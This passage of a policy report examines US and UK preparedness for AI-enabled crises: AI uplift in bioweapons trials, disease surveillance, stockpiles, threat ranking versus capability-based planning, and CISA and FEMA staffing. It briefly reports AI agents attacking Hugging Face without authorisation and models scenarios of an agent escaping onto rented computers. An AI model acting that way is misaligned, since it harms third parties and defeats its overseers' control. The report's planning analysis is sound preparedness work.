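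The models' own mistakes may have mattered as much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. It looked at how they chose the materials and method for one of the tasks, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the manual part could therefore be as high as 41%, not the 21% the earlier count implied.

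Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This is a good reason to expect a new trial to find more uplift, though it is not a trial result. More than half of the 29 still failed, and nobody knows how the others would have done with better advice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and warn biosecurity officials against treating inexperience in the laboratory as a security strategy. On present evidence, inexperience stops most beginners, but officials cannot count on that to continue.

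Written tests are also becoming less useful as a warning. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test tasks no longer reveal anything about new models, and that recent gains are mostly in the hard tasks thought to matter for real-world risks. An agency that receives only an average score would miss both changes.

### What developers report about newer models

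OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" risk in biology and chemistry since July 2025. Under its rules, a model is High if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The company had no definitive proof that its model could do so, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out.

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher. The lower threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do far more damage. The lower threshold is already serious for homeland security agencies because most existing plans deal with known agents.

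Anthropic has also tested people who already know biology. In a 2026 trial of planning tasks, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable. Nobody seems to have run a laboratory trial with experts, which is a serious omission because trained people have fewer gaps for AI to fill. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist at an Army laboratory.

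Outsiders cannot fully check these company findings, and the companies' statements are not always consistent. In April 2026, biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed advice on weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Five months later, Anthropic decided that its lower threshold had been reached. Developers have commercial reasons both to play down dangers that require costly safeguards and to advertise how capable their models are.

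The newest trial is a small test by the AI developer Reflection, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It compared how much Reflection's model Beam and the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can already download, helped beginners with planning. Beam helped less. This suggests that releasing Beam adds little to the help already available, but the test did not measure how much either model adds to an internet search, and it involved no laboratory work. Reflection says its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

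The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's article proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests still predict anything. Two such trials a year would cost about $4 million, which is a lot for the Commerce Department's $10 million testing centre but very little for DHS. The United Kingdom is spending more and has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

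Releasing a model before trial results are in is riskier when the model is open, because the company cannot recall it if a trial turns out badly. Developers of open models therefore need the evidence before release.

Evidence on chemical weapons is thinner, because the main laboratory trials do not cover them, although the developers' thresholds do. History suggests that knowledge is only part of the difficulty. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production plant, yet its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than a well-executed attack could have. AI advice might help a group like that more than it would help a lone beginner.

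### How soon agencies would notice an attack

Agencies can prepare to detect an attack without knowing how likely it is or whether AI played a part. A chemical attack is usually noticed within minutes or hours because people in one place fall ill together. After a biological attack, people may feel well for days, and doctors lose the time when treatment works best.

DHS has run BioWatch, its programme for detecting airborne biological agents, since 2003. Samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas draw air through filters, which staff collect by hand and take to a laboratory. A result can take 12 to 36 hours. In 2015 the GAO found that DHS lacked reliable information on what kinds of attack the system could detect. BioWatch had raised 149 alarms by the end of 2014, and none came from an attack.

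DHS's inspector general reported in 2021 that BioWatch operated in only 22 states and routinely tested for only some of the agents the department knew to be threats. DHS cancelled an automated replacement in 2014, and the GAO warned in 2021 that the next replacement project faced serious technical problems. The proposal to dissolve the weapons-of-mass-destruction office, which runs BioWatch, makes another replacement harder to plan. According to SFist's summary of the New York Times report, the administration has also scaled back some biodefence funding and left key federal posts empty.

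Wastewater monitoring can detect some of what BioWatch misses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started a national system in 2020 to track COVID-19, and it grew to more than 1,000 sites. Infected people shed traces of a virus into the sewers, often before they see a doctor, so the system can show an outbreak spreading however it began. It is less useful against an agent that does not spread from person to person. Most sites also test only for a short list of known diseases. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a pathogen not on the list, but this costs more. In 2025 the administration proposed cutting the system's budget from about $125 million a year to about $25 million.

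Neither system is a substitute for an alert doctor and a good laboratory. A physician in Florida recognised the first case of the 2001 anthrax attacks from a patient's symptoms and a routine sample. If money is short, agencies would do better to protect hospital laboratories and wastewater sequencing than to extend BioWatch in its present form, because the laboratories and sequencing also detect natural outbreaks.

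### Medicines for known and unknown agents

The Department of Health and Human Services, not DHS, controls most of the medical response. Its Strategic National Stockpile holds vaccines, antibiotics, antidotes and equipment for emergencies that exhaust local supplies. Patients need nerve-agent antidotes too quickly to wait for delivery from a central warehouse, so the stockpile also keeps containers of them at more than 1,300 places around the country.

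In 2022 the GAO reported that the stockpile held most types of medicine that federal experts recommended, but often in smaller quantities than they advised. Officials blamed the budget. Such shortages matter even if AI adds only a little to the threat, because AI would first make known weapons easier to produce, and medicines already exist for those.

A new or altered pathogen would require a new vaccine or drug, and the faster it was developed, the more people it would save. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Manufacturers can redesign this type of vaccine within days of learning a virus's genetic code, though testing and production take months. The department said it would put the money into other vaccine technologies it considered safer and more broadly effective. Until one of them proves as fast, the country has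 fewer ways to respond to an unfamiliar virus, and hospitals would depend for longer on masks, isolation rooms and enough nurses to staff them.

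## Whether the threats can be judged in advance

If a health department can afford either more antibiotics for known agents or faster vaccine development for unknown ones, it has to judge which threat is worse. DHS has to make the same kind of choice among cyber defence, disease detection, backup power and plans for AI agents that escape control. Governments usually rank threats by their estimated likelihood and harm, then prepare for the top ones first. Capability-based planning, the method behind FEMA's list of core capabilities, instead means building the abilities that would be useful in the most scenarios.

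Ranking threats requires estimating how likely each one is, and AI-enabled threats have little history on which to base an estimate. Capability-based planning does not require likelihoods, but planners who use it need another way to decide what not to buy.

### When the likelihood is a guess

The usual way to rank threats is by expected harm, which is the likelihood of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. If a region has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a winter storm that would kill 50 people, the expected harm is five deaths a year. A chemical-plant fire that would also kill 50 people, but has a 1 in 50 chance each year, has an expected harm of one death a year.

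In a hypothetical case, specialists agree that an AI-assisted attack would kill 20,000 people, but their estimates of its likelihood differ by a factor of a hundred.

| Threat | Deaths if it happens | Yearly likelihood | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter storm | 50 | 1 in 10 | 5 |
| Chemical-plant fire | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 |
| AI-assisted attack, low estimate | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
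| AI-assisted attack, middle estimate | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| AI-assisted attack, high estimate | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |

The attack ranks last on the low estimate, second on the middle one and first on the high one. It overtakes the storm at a likelihood of 1 in 4,000, so the agency only has to know whether the true likelihood is above or below that figure. The agency could use weather records to settle such a question about a storm. But a century without an attack would prove little, because even the high estimate implies a 90% chance of that.

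Expert judgement has been an unreliable substitute for records. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help the beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial, while the UK's AI Security Institute underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. Both forecasts were about what AI can do, which researchers can at least test, but the likelihood of an attack also depends on who wants to carry one out.

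### How the United States ranks threats

DHS has prepared a Homeland Threat Assessment every year since 2020. According to MeriTalk's summary of the 2024 edition, the department expected adversaries to use AI to make disinformation more believable and cyberattacks harder to detect. It also said that attackers had begun testing AI-developed malware against targets such as pipelines and railways. DHS used words such as "likely" in these forecasts, which a utility can't easily compare with the odds of a flood.

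The last public edition of DHS's Homeland Threat Assessment, for 2025, came out in October 2024, before any of the models that have since taken over the UK institute's simulated networks. In it, DHS expected the overall threat to "remain high", according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Publishes 2025 Homeland Threat Assessment*. The Independent's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026) reported that the department had not published another edition by March 2026.

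*Leaked Doc*, by the journalist Klippenstein, describes a leaked draft of the 2026 edition. The draft covers border security, critical infrastructure, the economy and public safety, and it names violent extremism by Americans as the greatest threat. It lists cyber threats among many other dangers, and Klippenstein's account does not mention AI. No independent source has confirmed the draft, and DHS may have changed it since.

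In a threat assessment published in March 2026, the intelligence agencies named AI and quantum computing as critical emerging technologies (Wang, 2026, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*). The assessment covers only the coming year. That is enough for deciding where to send investigators, but a water utility choosing controllers that will stay in service for decades needs a much longer forecast.

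The planned National Risk Register could assess risks further ahead. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) describes its purpose as measuring risks to national infrastructure, related systems and their users in order to guide spending. According to BillTrack50's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, Executive Order 14239 allowed 240 days to create the register, so it was due in mid-November 2025. Seven months later, the White House was still describing it as something to implement.

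The administration also wants resilience spending to have clear performance metrics and measurable returns. A register built around such measures would probably favour familiar hazards, because a county can show that a new levee halved its flood damage but can't show a similar result for an attack that has never happened.

### What auditors found in the AI risk assessments

The government has tried to assess AI risks to infrastructure sector by sector. The 2023 executive order on AI gave nine lead agencies, such as the Department of Energy for power, 90 days to report on their sectors. They submitted 17 assessments by January 2024, covering all 16 infrastructure sectors and the election subsector. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked each assessment for six basic activities.

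| Activity | Assessments that did it in full, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 |
| Identify how the sector uses or could use AI | 17 |
| Identify the risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 |
| Match those remedies to the risks | 0 |

The agencies listed uses of AI and remedies well, but only one of the 17 assessments gave any likelihoods. Without them, the agencies could not calculate the level of risk and so had no sound basis for matching remedies to dangers. An operator reading an assessment without likelihoods would learn that AI might help attackers and that backup systems are a good idea, but not whether to buy a backup system or train staff first.

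Agencies blamed the short deadline, the pace of change and DHS's template, which had not included likelihood. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully cover likelihood. The department agreed to fill the gap by 31 March 2025. It missed that date, and by February 2026 it expected to finish on 31 March 2027. DHS told GAO that it had paused the underlying infrastructure policy for the review that followed Executive Order 14239. In May 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open. By then, Trump had revoked the 2023 order that required the assessments every year.

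The auditors were right that a list of remedies without a measure of risk does little to help operators set a budget. But adding a field for risk to the template will not produce a reliable estimate. CISA officials told the auditors that there was little historical data on AI in these sectors, and that this might continue. If DHS finishes the template in 2027, agencies may enter guesses as uncertain as those for the invented attack. DHS would do better to ask them for a range and for the evidence that would narrow it.

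### The British register and the wrong pandemic

The United Kingdom has a more developed ranking system, which COVID-19 tested severely. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's crisis planning, compiles a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible, and place it on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period, and officials judge impact in seven categories.

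Pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, and a pandemic did come. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains that the preparations had not allowed for spread by people without symptoms, the defining feature of COVID-19. If people without symptoms can infect others, much of the spread continues even when the sick stay at home. The Cabinet Office acknowledges in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that the government had based its worst case on influenza, and says it now plans for all five routes by which a disease can spread.

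The ranking was correct, which weakens this as evidence against ranking threats. The officials' mistake was to plan in detail for only one version of the top threat. Planners could make the same mistake with AI. If they treat a criminal gang as the worst case for a cyberattack, they will assume there is somebody to arrest, and their plan will fit badly when the intruder is a company's own test agent, as at Hugging Face.

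The UK government is trying to correct the method. It said in June 2025 that it had reformed the risk assessment extensively but had to go further. A current review is considering several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet identified among the most significant risks. A register can therefore include a risk with an unknown cause if officials have seen something like it before.

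### Where AI falls outside the British system

AI threats still fit the system poorly. Mengesha and colleagues say the classified assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The Cabinet Office gives a slightly longer period, "the next two to five years". Under either rule, officials would have to leave out a danger they expect in 2033, even if preparing for it would take until then.

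Officials must agree on a likelihood before they can enter a risk at all, which is a bigger obstacle than the likelihood floor. Some forecasts put extreme AI risks well above 1 in 100,000 a year, so the floor alone would not exclude them.

British officials have so far classed AI as a "chronic" risk, a slow pressure on society, rather than an acute one that could cause an emergency. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, confirmed this in a February 2026 written answer about loss of control, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The science and technology department keeps loss-of-control scenarios in a separate register of AI risks. Emergency planners work from the acute list, although the separate register may be sensible for research.

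The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July, the day after OpenAI's agents ended their attack on Hugging Face. According to Defence Online (2026), officials had added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water, data infrastructure and police systems. They also added "digital resilience failure", drawing on the CrowdStrike outage two years earlier, and removed disruption to Russian gas supplies because the country no longer depends on them. The government said AI was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common, so it treats AI as something that worsens an existing risk. This approach covers ARTEX reasonably well, but it does not cover an agent that attacks without being told to.

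The UK also runs a National Capabilities Assessment to judge whether the government could cope. In 2026 officials examined all 23 of its response capabilities and, for the first time, set up a team to challenge the results, with support from the Government Office for Science. The findings are internal, and the Cabinet Office says only that it is acting on them. A parallel review of local responders has covered areas including cyberattacks, telecoms, water supply, and chemical, biological and radiological emergencies, and has found gaps between local and national plans.

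This is the right kind of test, and the United States should copy it. But officials measure the capabilities against the reasonable worst-case scenarios from the risk assessment. If no scenario involves an AI agent running on rented computers, no one has to show that the government could get those computers switched off. Mengesha and colleagues want to supply the missing scenarios.

### Planning from capabilities

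Mengesha and colleagues, who worked in a research programme run by Arcadia Impact, published their four-step method in August 2026.

The paper covers four classes of crisis: loss of control, dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class, the scenarios differ in their answers to three yes-or-no questions, which gives eight possible combinations. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated in a few hands, and whether the AI acted without human approval. If several scenarios fitted a combination, the paper used the most severe one. It gives the total number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

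The questions are meant to make planners write down cases they would otherwise overlook. Of 15 scenarios that the US government once used to decide which capabilities it needed, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. If planners had been required to describe an unintended attack, carried out without approval by an AI that few people could use, they would have described something close to the break-in at Hugging Face, which the three scenarios from 2024 did not cover.

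This method lists 65 things a government might do, which it calls capabilities. Each one pairs an action with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "compute" means cutting off the computers a system runs on, while "contain" paired with "deployment" means stopping a model that people are already using.

**Rate each capability in each scenario.** The rater answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and gives two scores.

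| Rating | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (*A*) | Does this crisis create a need for the capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable (*D*) | Could a competent government use it in time without preparing it beforehand? | Yes or no |
| Necessary (*N*) | Would the response fail without it, because nothing can replace it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (*E*) | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
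| Externalities (*X*) | How much harm would the measure itself do? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (harm that lasts for years or falls on people the crisis hardly threatened) |

If the capability is not applicable, the rater stops there. Otherwise, the rater writes down the reasons before the scores. The scales are coarse because a few raters can agree on "major" or "negligible" more reliably than on a score out of 100.

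**Apply a decision rule.** The government chooses what it cares about, and the rule turns the ratings into an order of priority. The "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many futures and seldom backfire. For each capability, planners count the scenarios that meet three conditions at once:

no-regret count = number of scenarios in which *A* = yes, *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2

A "decisive-only" rule keeps the limit on externalities but requires *E* = 3, so it counts only the cases where the capability would change the course of the crisis. Other rules count only measures that harm nobody outside the government, or only those with no substitute. Every rule uses the same ratings, so a new minister with different priorities can change the rule without redoing the ratings.

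### A small example

The table applies the first two rules to three capabilities and four scenarios. All the ratings are invented, and a dash means the capability does not apply.

| Capability | Gang locks hospital records | AI agent escapes onto rented computers | Attacker releases a known pathogen | Faulty AI agent blacks out a region | No-regret count | Decisive-only count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
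| Lead agency with an up-to-date contact list | *E* 2, *X* 1 | *E* 2, *X* 1 | *E* 2, *X* 1 | *E* 2, *X* 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Power to have computers disconnected | *E* 2, *X* 3 | *E* 3, *X* 2 | – | *E* 3, *X* 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stock of medicines | – | – | *E* 3, *X* 1 | – | 1 | 1 |

In the hospital case, the power to disconnect computers fails because the gang is using a cloud service that other hospitals also need. Shutting the service down would harm patients the gang's attack had not affected, so the measure scores 3 for externalities.

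The contact list ranks first under the no-regret rule because it helps a little in every case. Under the decisive-only rule, the power to disconnect computers ranks first and the contact list ranks last, because a telephone call alone never ends a crisis. A government that wants to be somewhat better prepared for anything would therefore start with the contact list, while one that fears a few crises above all others would start with the power to disconnect computers.

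The choice of scenarios also affects the result. If a planner who worries about disease adds three more pathogen releases with the same ratings, the medicines meet the no-regret conditions in four of seven scenarios and overtake the power to disconnect computers, which stays at two. Pathogens then count for more than half of the total, although nobody has stated how likely they are. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this effect, which is why the yes-or-no questions should be settled before anyone writes a scenario.

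### What the pilot found

The team itself rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and also tried using AI models as raters. A full exercise with 28 scenarios would need 1,820 ratings per round, and several rounds to see whether experts agree.

Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. Both were useful in almost every scenario but almost never decisive. Mobilising institutions was decisive in just 4% of scenarios (about one), while containing a model already in use was decisive in 32% (about nine), the highest share of any capability.

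Mengesha and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from the agreement among the other rules. If it holds up, a government could begin with coordination before settling how likely each threat is or how much risk it will accept. Two of the steps they suggest cost very little: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking which working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators already exist. Governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, when they needed them already in place.

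The advice is sound, but the method may overrate coordination. Counting the scenarios a measure applies to will always favour one that applies to all of them. Raters are also told to assume that the capabilities a measure depends on are missing and that the capabilities needed after it are in place, which adds to the bias. Coordination mostly comes early in a response, so raters judge it as if the organisations being contacted can act, while they judge containment, which comes later, as if the earlier steps had not been taken. In practice, a lead agency may call a cloud company and learn that the company has no means of isolating one customer. The agency's contact list would then be much less useful than the ratings suggest.

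The pilot also gives tentative estimates of the gap between what a government would need and what it could field without preparation. The team put this gap at 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing health and security bodies can do part of the work. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. This suggests that adding capabilities one at a time may help little against loss of control until a government has nearly all of them.

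Agencies should not set budgets based on these figures. The raters were guessing about actions that no state has ever taken, and they assumed a generally competent government rather than CISA or a particular county with its current staff. Another team might also choose different scenarios. The pilot is most useful for showing that a small team can build such a table. DHS could repeat the exercise with its own experts and all 65 capabilities.

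### Why budgets still need likelihoods

People who defend ranking have a strong reply. Agencies can't fund preparations for every crisis someone might invent, and without likelihoods nothing limits the list. The White House had this in mind when it asked for realistic assessments, and CISA's decision to concentrate on the most consequential systems follows the same reasoning.

Mengesha and colleagues concede much of this. They expect a broad set of scenarios to produce far more capabilities than any government can afford, and their ratings rank those capabilities by priority but don't show how much to spend on each. Planners can account for likelihood by giving some scenarios more weight, but that brings back the uncertainty the method was meant to avoid.

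A planner who refuses to state a threat's likelihood still acts on one, because each purchase is worthwhile only if the threat is likely enough. The planner can calculate how likely the threat would have to be to justify a purchase. The calculations below use the invented attack that would kill 20,000 people and value each life saved at $10 million, close to the figures US regulators use. The costs and lives saved are also invented.

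| Preparation | Cost per year | Lives saved if the attack happens | Worth the cost if the yearly likelihood is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact list and one short drill | $20,000 | 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Extra stock of medicines for this attack alone | $100 million | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Specialists put the likelihood of this attack between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The contact list is worth its cost even at the lowest estimate, so the agency can write it without settling which estimate is right. The medicines are worth buying only if the highest estimate is right. If they would also treat patients in natural outbreaks, the agency could justify buying them at a lower likelihood, which is a good reason to prefer supplies with several uses.

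Agencies should therefore use capability-based planning to choose cheap, widely useful preparations, and make them now, without waiting for a risk register or a new template. Ranking threats suits expensive preparations that serve a single purpose, since it is mainly for these that agencies need better estimates of likelihood. Laboratory trials and tests of new models can repay their cost here by narrowing the range of estimates before anyone signs a contract.

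Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine when to make the expensive purchases. Agencies would have to choose the signal that would trigger them. For the medicines, it could be a laboratory trial in which AI makes beginners several times as likely to succeed. Agencies would agree on the supplier and contract terms beforehand so that they could place the order that week.

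## Whether agencies have the staff, money and local reach

Agencies need staff even to keep a contact list current and answer the calls. CISA and FEMA, which would do much of that work, have both lost staff since January 2025. The administration is now rehiring at CISA, and Congress has given FEMA more money than the President requested. The shortage is worse in local governments and small utilities, which have gained responsibility while losing federal help. The federal government also has few AI specialists and no quick way to bring in more during a crisis.

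### CISA's cuts and its hiring drive

CISA had 3,732 positions when the administration proposed its first cuts. *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people, including contractors. Many employees left without waiting to be dismissed. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, about 600 accepted a single DHS buyout offer, nearly all senior officials left, and some staff reportedly had to move to immigration enforcement.

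| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 3,732 | Positions at CISA |
| 2026 budget request | 2,649 | Positions the administration wanted to keep |
| June 2026 | About 600 | Extra staff that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin thought CISA needed |
| September 2026 | About 250 | Prospective hires waiting for a security clearance |
| 19 November 2026 | Nearly 1,000 | Shortfall in staff compared with January 2025 |
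| 25 November 2026 | More than 200 | People newly added to critical roles |
| Months after November | More than 400 | Further hires the White House expects |

A shortfall of 1,000 is about 27% of the original positions. Politicians usually put it at a third, possibly because some positions were already vacant when the cuts began.

The November hiring figures come from the White House release *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which also announced that CISA had waived its hiring limits. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* notes that the White House did not say how large the agency would become. If the shortfall already accounts for the first 200 hires, another 400 would leave CISA about 600 people below its January 2025 level. If not, the gap would be about 400. Both estimates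 assume that nobody else leaves.

The administration wants to shrink CISA because it says the agency censored conservatives through its work on misinformation and should concentrate on defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. But its 2027 budget request would also cut infrastructure protection, along with election security and work with outside partners. The request would remove $385 million and about 867 positions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. The administration is also hiring for CISA, although the cuts would reduce the agency's staff unless most of those positions are vacant.

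New hires may not replace what CISA lost. One of those who left was David Stern, the driving force behind an important programme for warning organisations about ransomware. The agency's headcount is better established than the effects of the cuts on its work. In August 2026 House Democrats wrote that little was known about those effects and asked the GAO to examine them, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026).

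### What Congress voted and who runs the agency

The administration wanted to cut CISA's 2026 budget by about $500 million, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). Congress accepted most of this first cut but attached conditions, agreeing on $2.6 billion, down from roughly $3 billion when Trump took office.

They also told CISA to keep "sufficient" staff for its legal duties, at least ten regional offices, and at least one cybersecurity adviser for each state or territory (Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026)). "Sufficient" is hard to enforce without a number. The agreement included $20 million for critical posts, split evenly among five programmes. If each specialist cost $200,000 a year, that would pay for 100 people, about a tenth of the number lost.

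The DHS funding bill became law on 30 April 2026, seven months into the budget year. Its passage ended a shutdown of the department, according to the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy.

For 2027, Senate appropriators propose about $2.68 billion, $77 million more than in 2026, including over $60 million for critical posts. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* adds that at least $5 million would go to AI-enabled security testing for civilian agencies. The proposal was not yet law in November. An agency that doesn't know whether it will gain or lose several hundred million dollars will struggle to offer specialists long-term careers.

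CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director for nearly two years. Jen Easterly left in January 2025, and Sean Plankey's nomination stalled until he withdrew in April 2026, according to Scripps News' *Trump nominee to lead election security agency says Jan. 6 was not*. Trump's next choice, Michael LoSapio, is chief information security officer at the software company Palantir. At his hearing on 19 November, he declined to say whether he would seek more money and promised to assess the gaps first.

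LoSapio also denied that the events of 6 January 2021 were an attack on the Capitol. A Democratic and a Republican senator then planned to put holds on his nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). If the Senate does not vote before January, he will face a Democratic majority. Nick Andersen, the acting director since February, can run daily operations, but he may leave before CISA's strategy to 2030 produces results.

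### FEMA and the larger share for states

FEMA's workforce fell from about 25,800 to 23,350 in the first five months of 2025, according to the GAO. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, says the administration also dismantled several important FEMA advisory bodies that year. FEMA does have a confirmed leader, Cameron Hamilton, whom the Senate approved on 7 August 2026 (WPTF, *Senate confirms Hamilton to lead FEMA*, 2026).

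Congress was more generous to FEMA than to CISA. The 2026 funding bill gave FEMA $5.7 billion, which was $873 million more than in 2025 and $1.4 billion more than the administration wanted, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The total included $494 million in homeland security grants for states and $584 million for high-risk urban areas. Such grants support general resilience because they can pay for equipment and training that also help in other emergencies, but they do not replace an experienced federal team during the first week of a disaster.

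The Texas floods of July 2025 showed what can happen when an agency lacks surge capacity, the ability to bring in extra qualified people within days when a crisis begins. Over five days, FEMA left up to 84% of calls to its helpline unanswered, and the average wait peaked at about an hour. FEMA officials told the GAO that they had cut surge support by about half earlier that year, after call volume began to return to normal.

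Banner and Backbone's *The Government Cut People First. Here’s What the Record Shows It Cost*, which quotes the GAO's findings, examines 12 federal lapses since January 2025 and finds official evidence linking only two of them, the helpline and the handling of paper tax returns, to lost capacity. The cuts therefore do not explain every failure. But FEMA made the helpline cut on its own initiative, which shows how easily an agency can give up reserve staff in a quiet period and need them a few months later. A hotline for AI incidents could face the same risk, because it would probably be quiet for most of the year too.

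States are supposed to fill much of the gap. The White House announced its June 2026 resilience strategy as "a return to federalism" that would empower citizens, companies, and state and local governments (EIN Presswire's *White House Unveils President Trump’s America First Resilience Strategy*). The announcement mentioned no new money for them. A reasonable argument for this policy is that governors know their own roads, hospitals and utilities better than Washington does. But a mountain county and a large coastal city don't have the same tax base or staff, and neither can investigate a frontier model.

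The National Guard, which governors normally command, is the states' main reserve for disasters and also helps with cyber defence, but the federal government can ask for the same troops. In 2025 West Virginia's governor sent a significant part of the state's Guard to Washington, DC, at Trump's request, even though West Virginia is one of the most flood-prone states. The Atlantic Council wants national planners to account for what states lose while their troops are away, though it does not object to federal missions themselves. It also recommends including governors in national risk assessments, which would be an inexpensive way to bring local knowledge into plans for AI incidents.

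Local governments now have to pay for a shared source of cyber help. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) sends warnings to state, local, tribal and territorial governments and helps them monitor their networks. CISA ended its funding agreement with the centre in September 2025, and members are now charged a fee. A state can afford the fee more easily than a small town, which may need the warnings more.

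In May 2026 Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, asked DHS for a plan by 1 July to help states and localities defend against AI-assisted hacking. He wanted the plan to cover rapid patching, risk assessments and ways to find AI talent, according to CyberScoop's *Sen. Schumer seeks DHS plan on AI cyber coordination*. The June executive order gave CISA part of this work, but in November senators were still arguing about whether CISA would continue the briefings that states and utilities already received.

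### One small water utility

In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller that regulated water pressure at a station run by the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, a small utility in western Pennsylvania. Staff switched the equipment off and ran the pumps by hand, and the drinking water stayed safe. The hackers had targeted an Israeli-made device used at many sites, and federal agencies believed they got in through the internet using weak or default passwords. The Associated Press reported that the authority had never had outside help with cybersecurity.

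Many American utilities are smaller than Aliquippa's. The table uses a hypothetical utility with six employees and a computer contractor who visits once a month. The requests in the table come mainly from the Five Eyes agencies and CISA.

| What agencies ask | What it takes at this utility | Help on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect equipment from the internet | A day's work, if someone knows which connections the suppliers use | CISA scans internet-facing systems free of charge |
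| Patch faster | Extra contractor visits and perhaps a pause in pumping | Advisories, but nobody to install the patch |
| Replace unsupported controllers | A large purchase and probably higher water bills | Federal cyber grants, where the state selects the project |
| Practise running by hand | Overtime for most of the staff | Guidance from CISA's CI Fortify initiative |
| Act on an urgent warning | Someone who attends the briefing and recognises the equipment | CISA briefings, while they last |

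The utility could do the first and fourth tasks this year at little cost. Together they would have prevented or limited an attack like the one on Aliquippa, whether or not the attacker used AI. The other tasks need money or skilled labour, which a free scan does not provide. Witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing on AI and cybersecurity said that better basic security at the state and local level would make AI-enabled defences more effective (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

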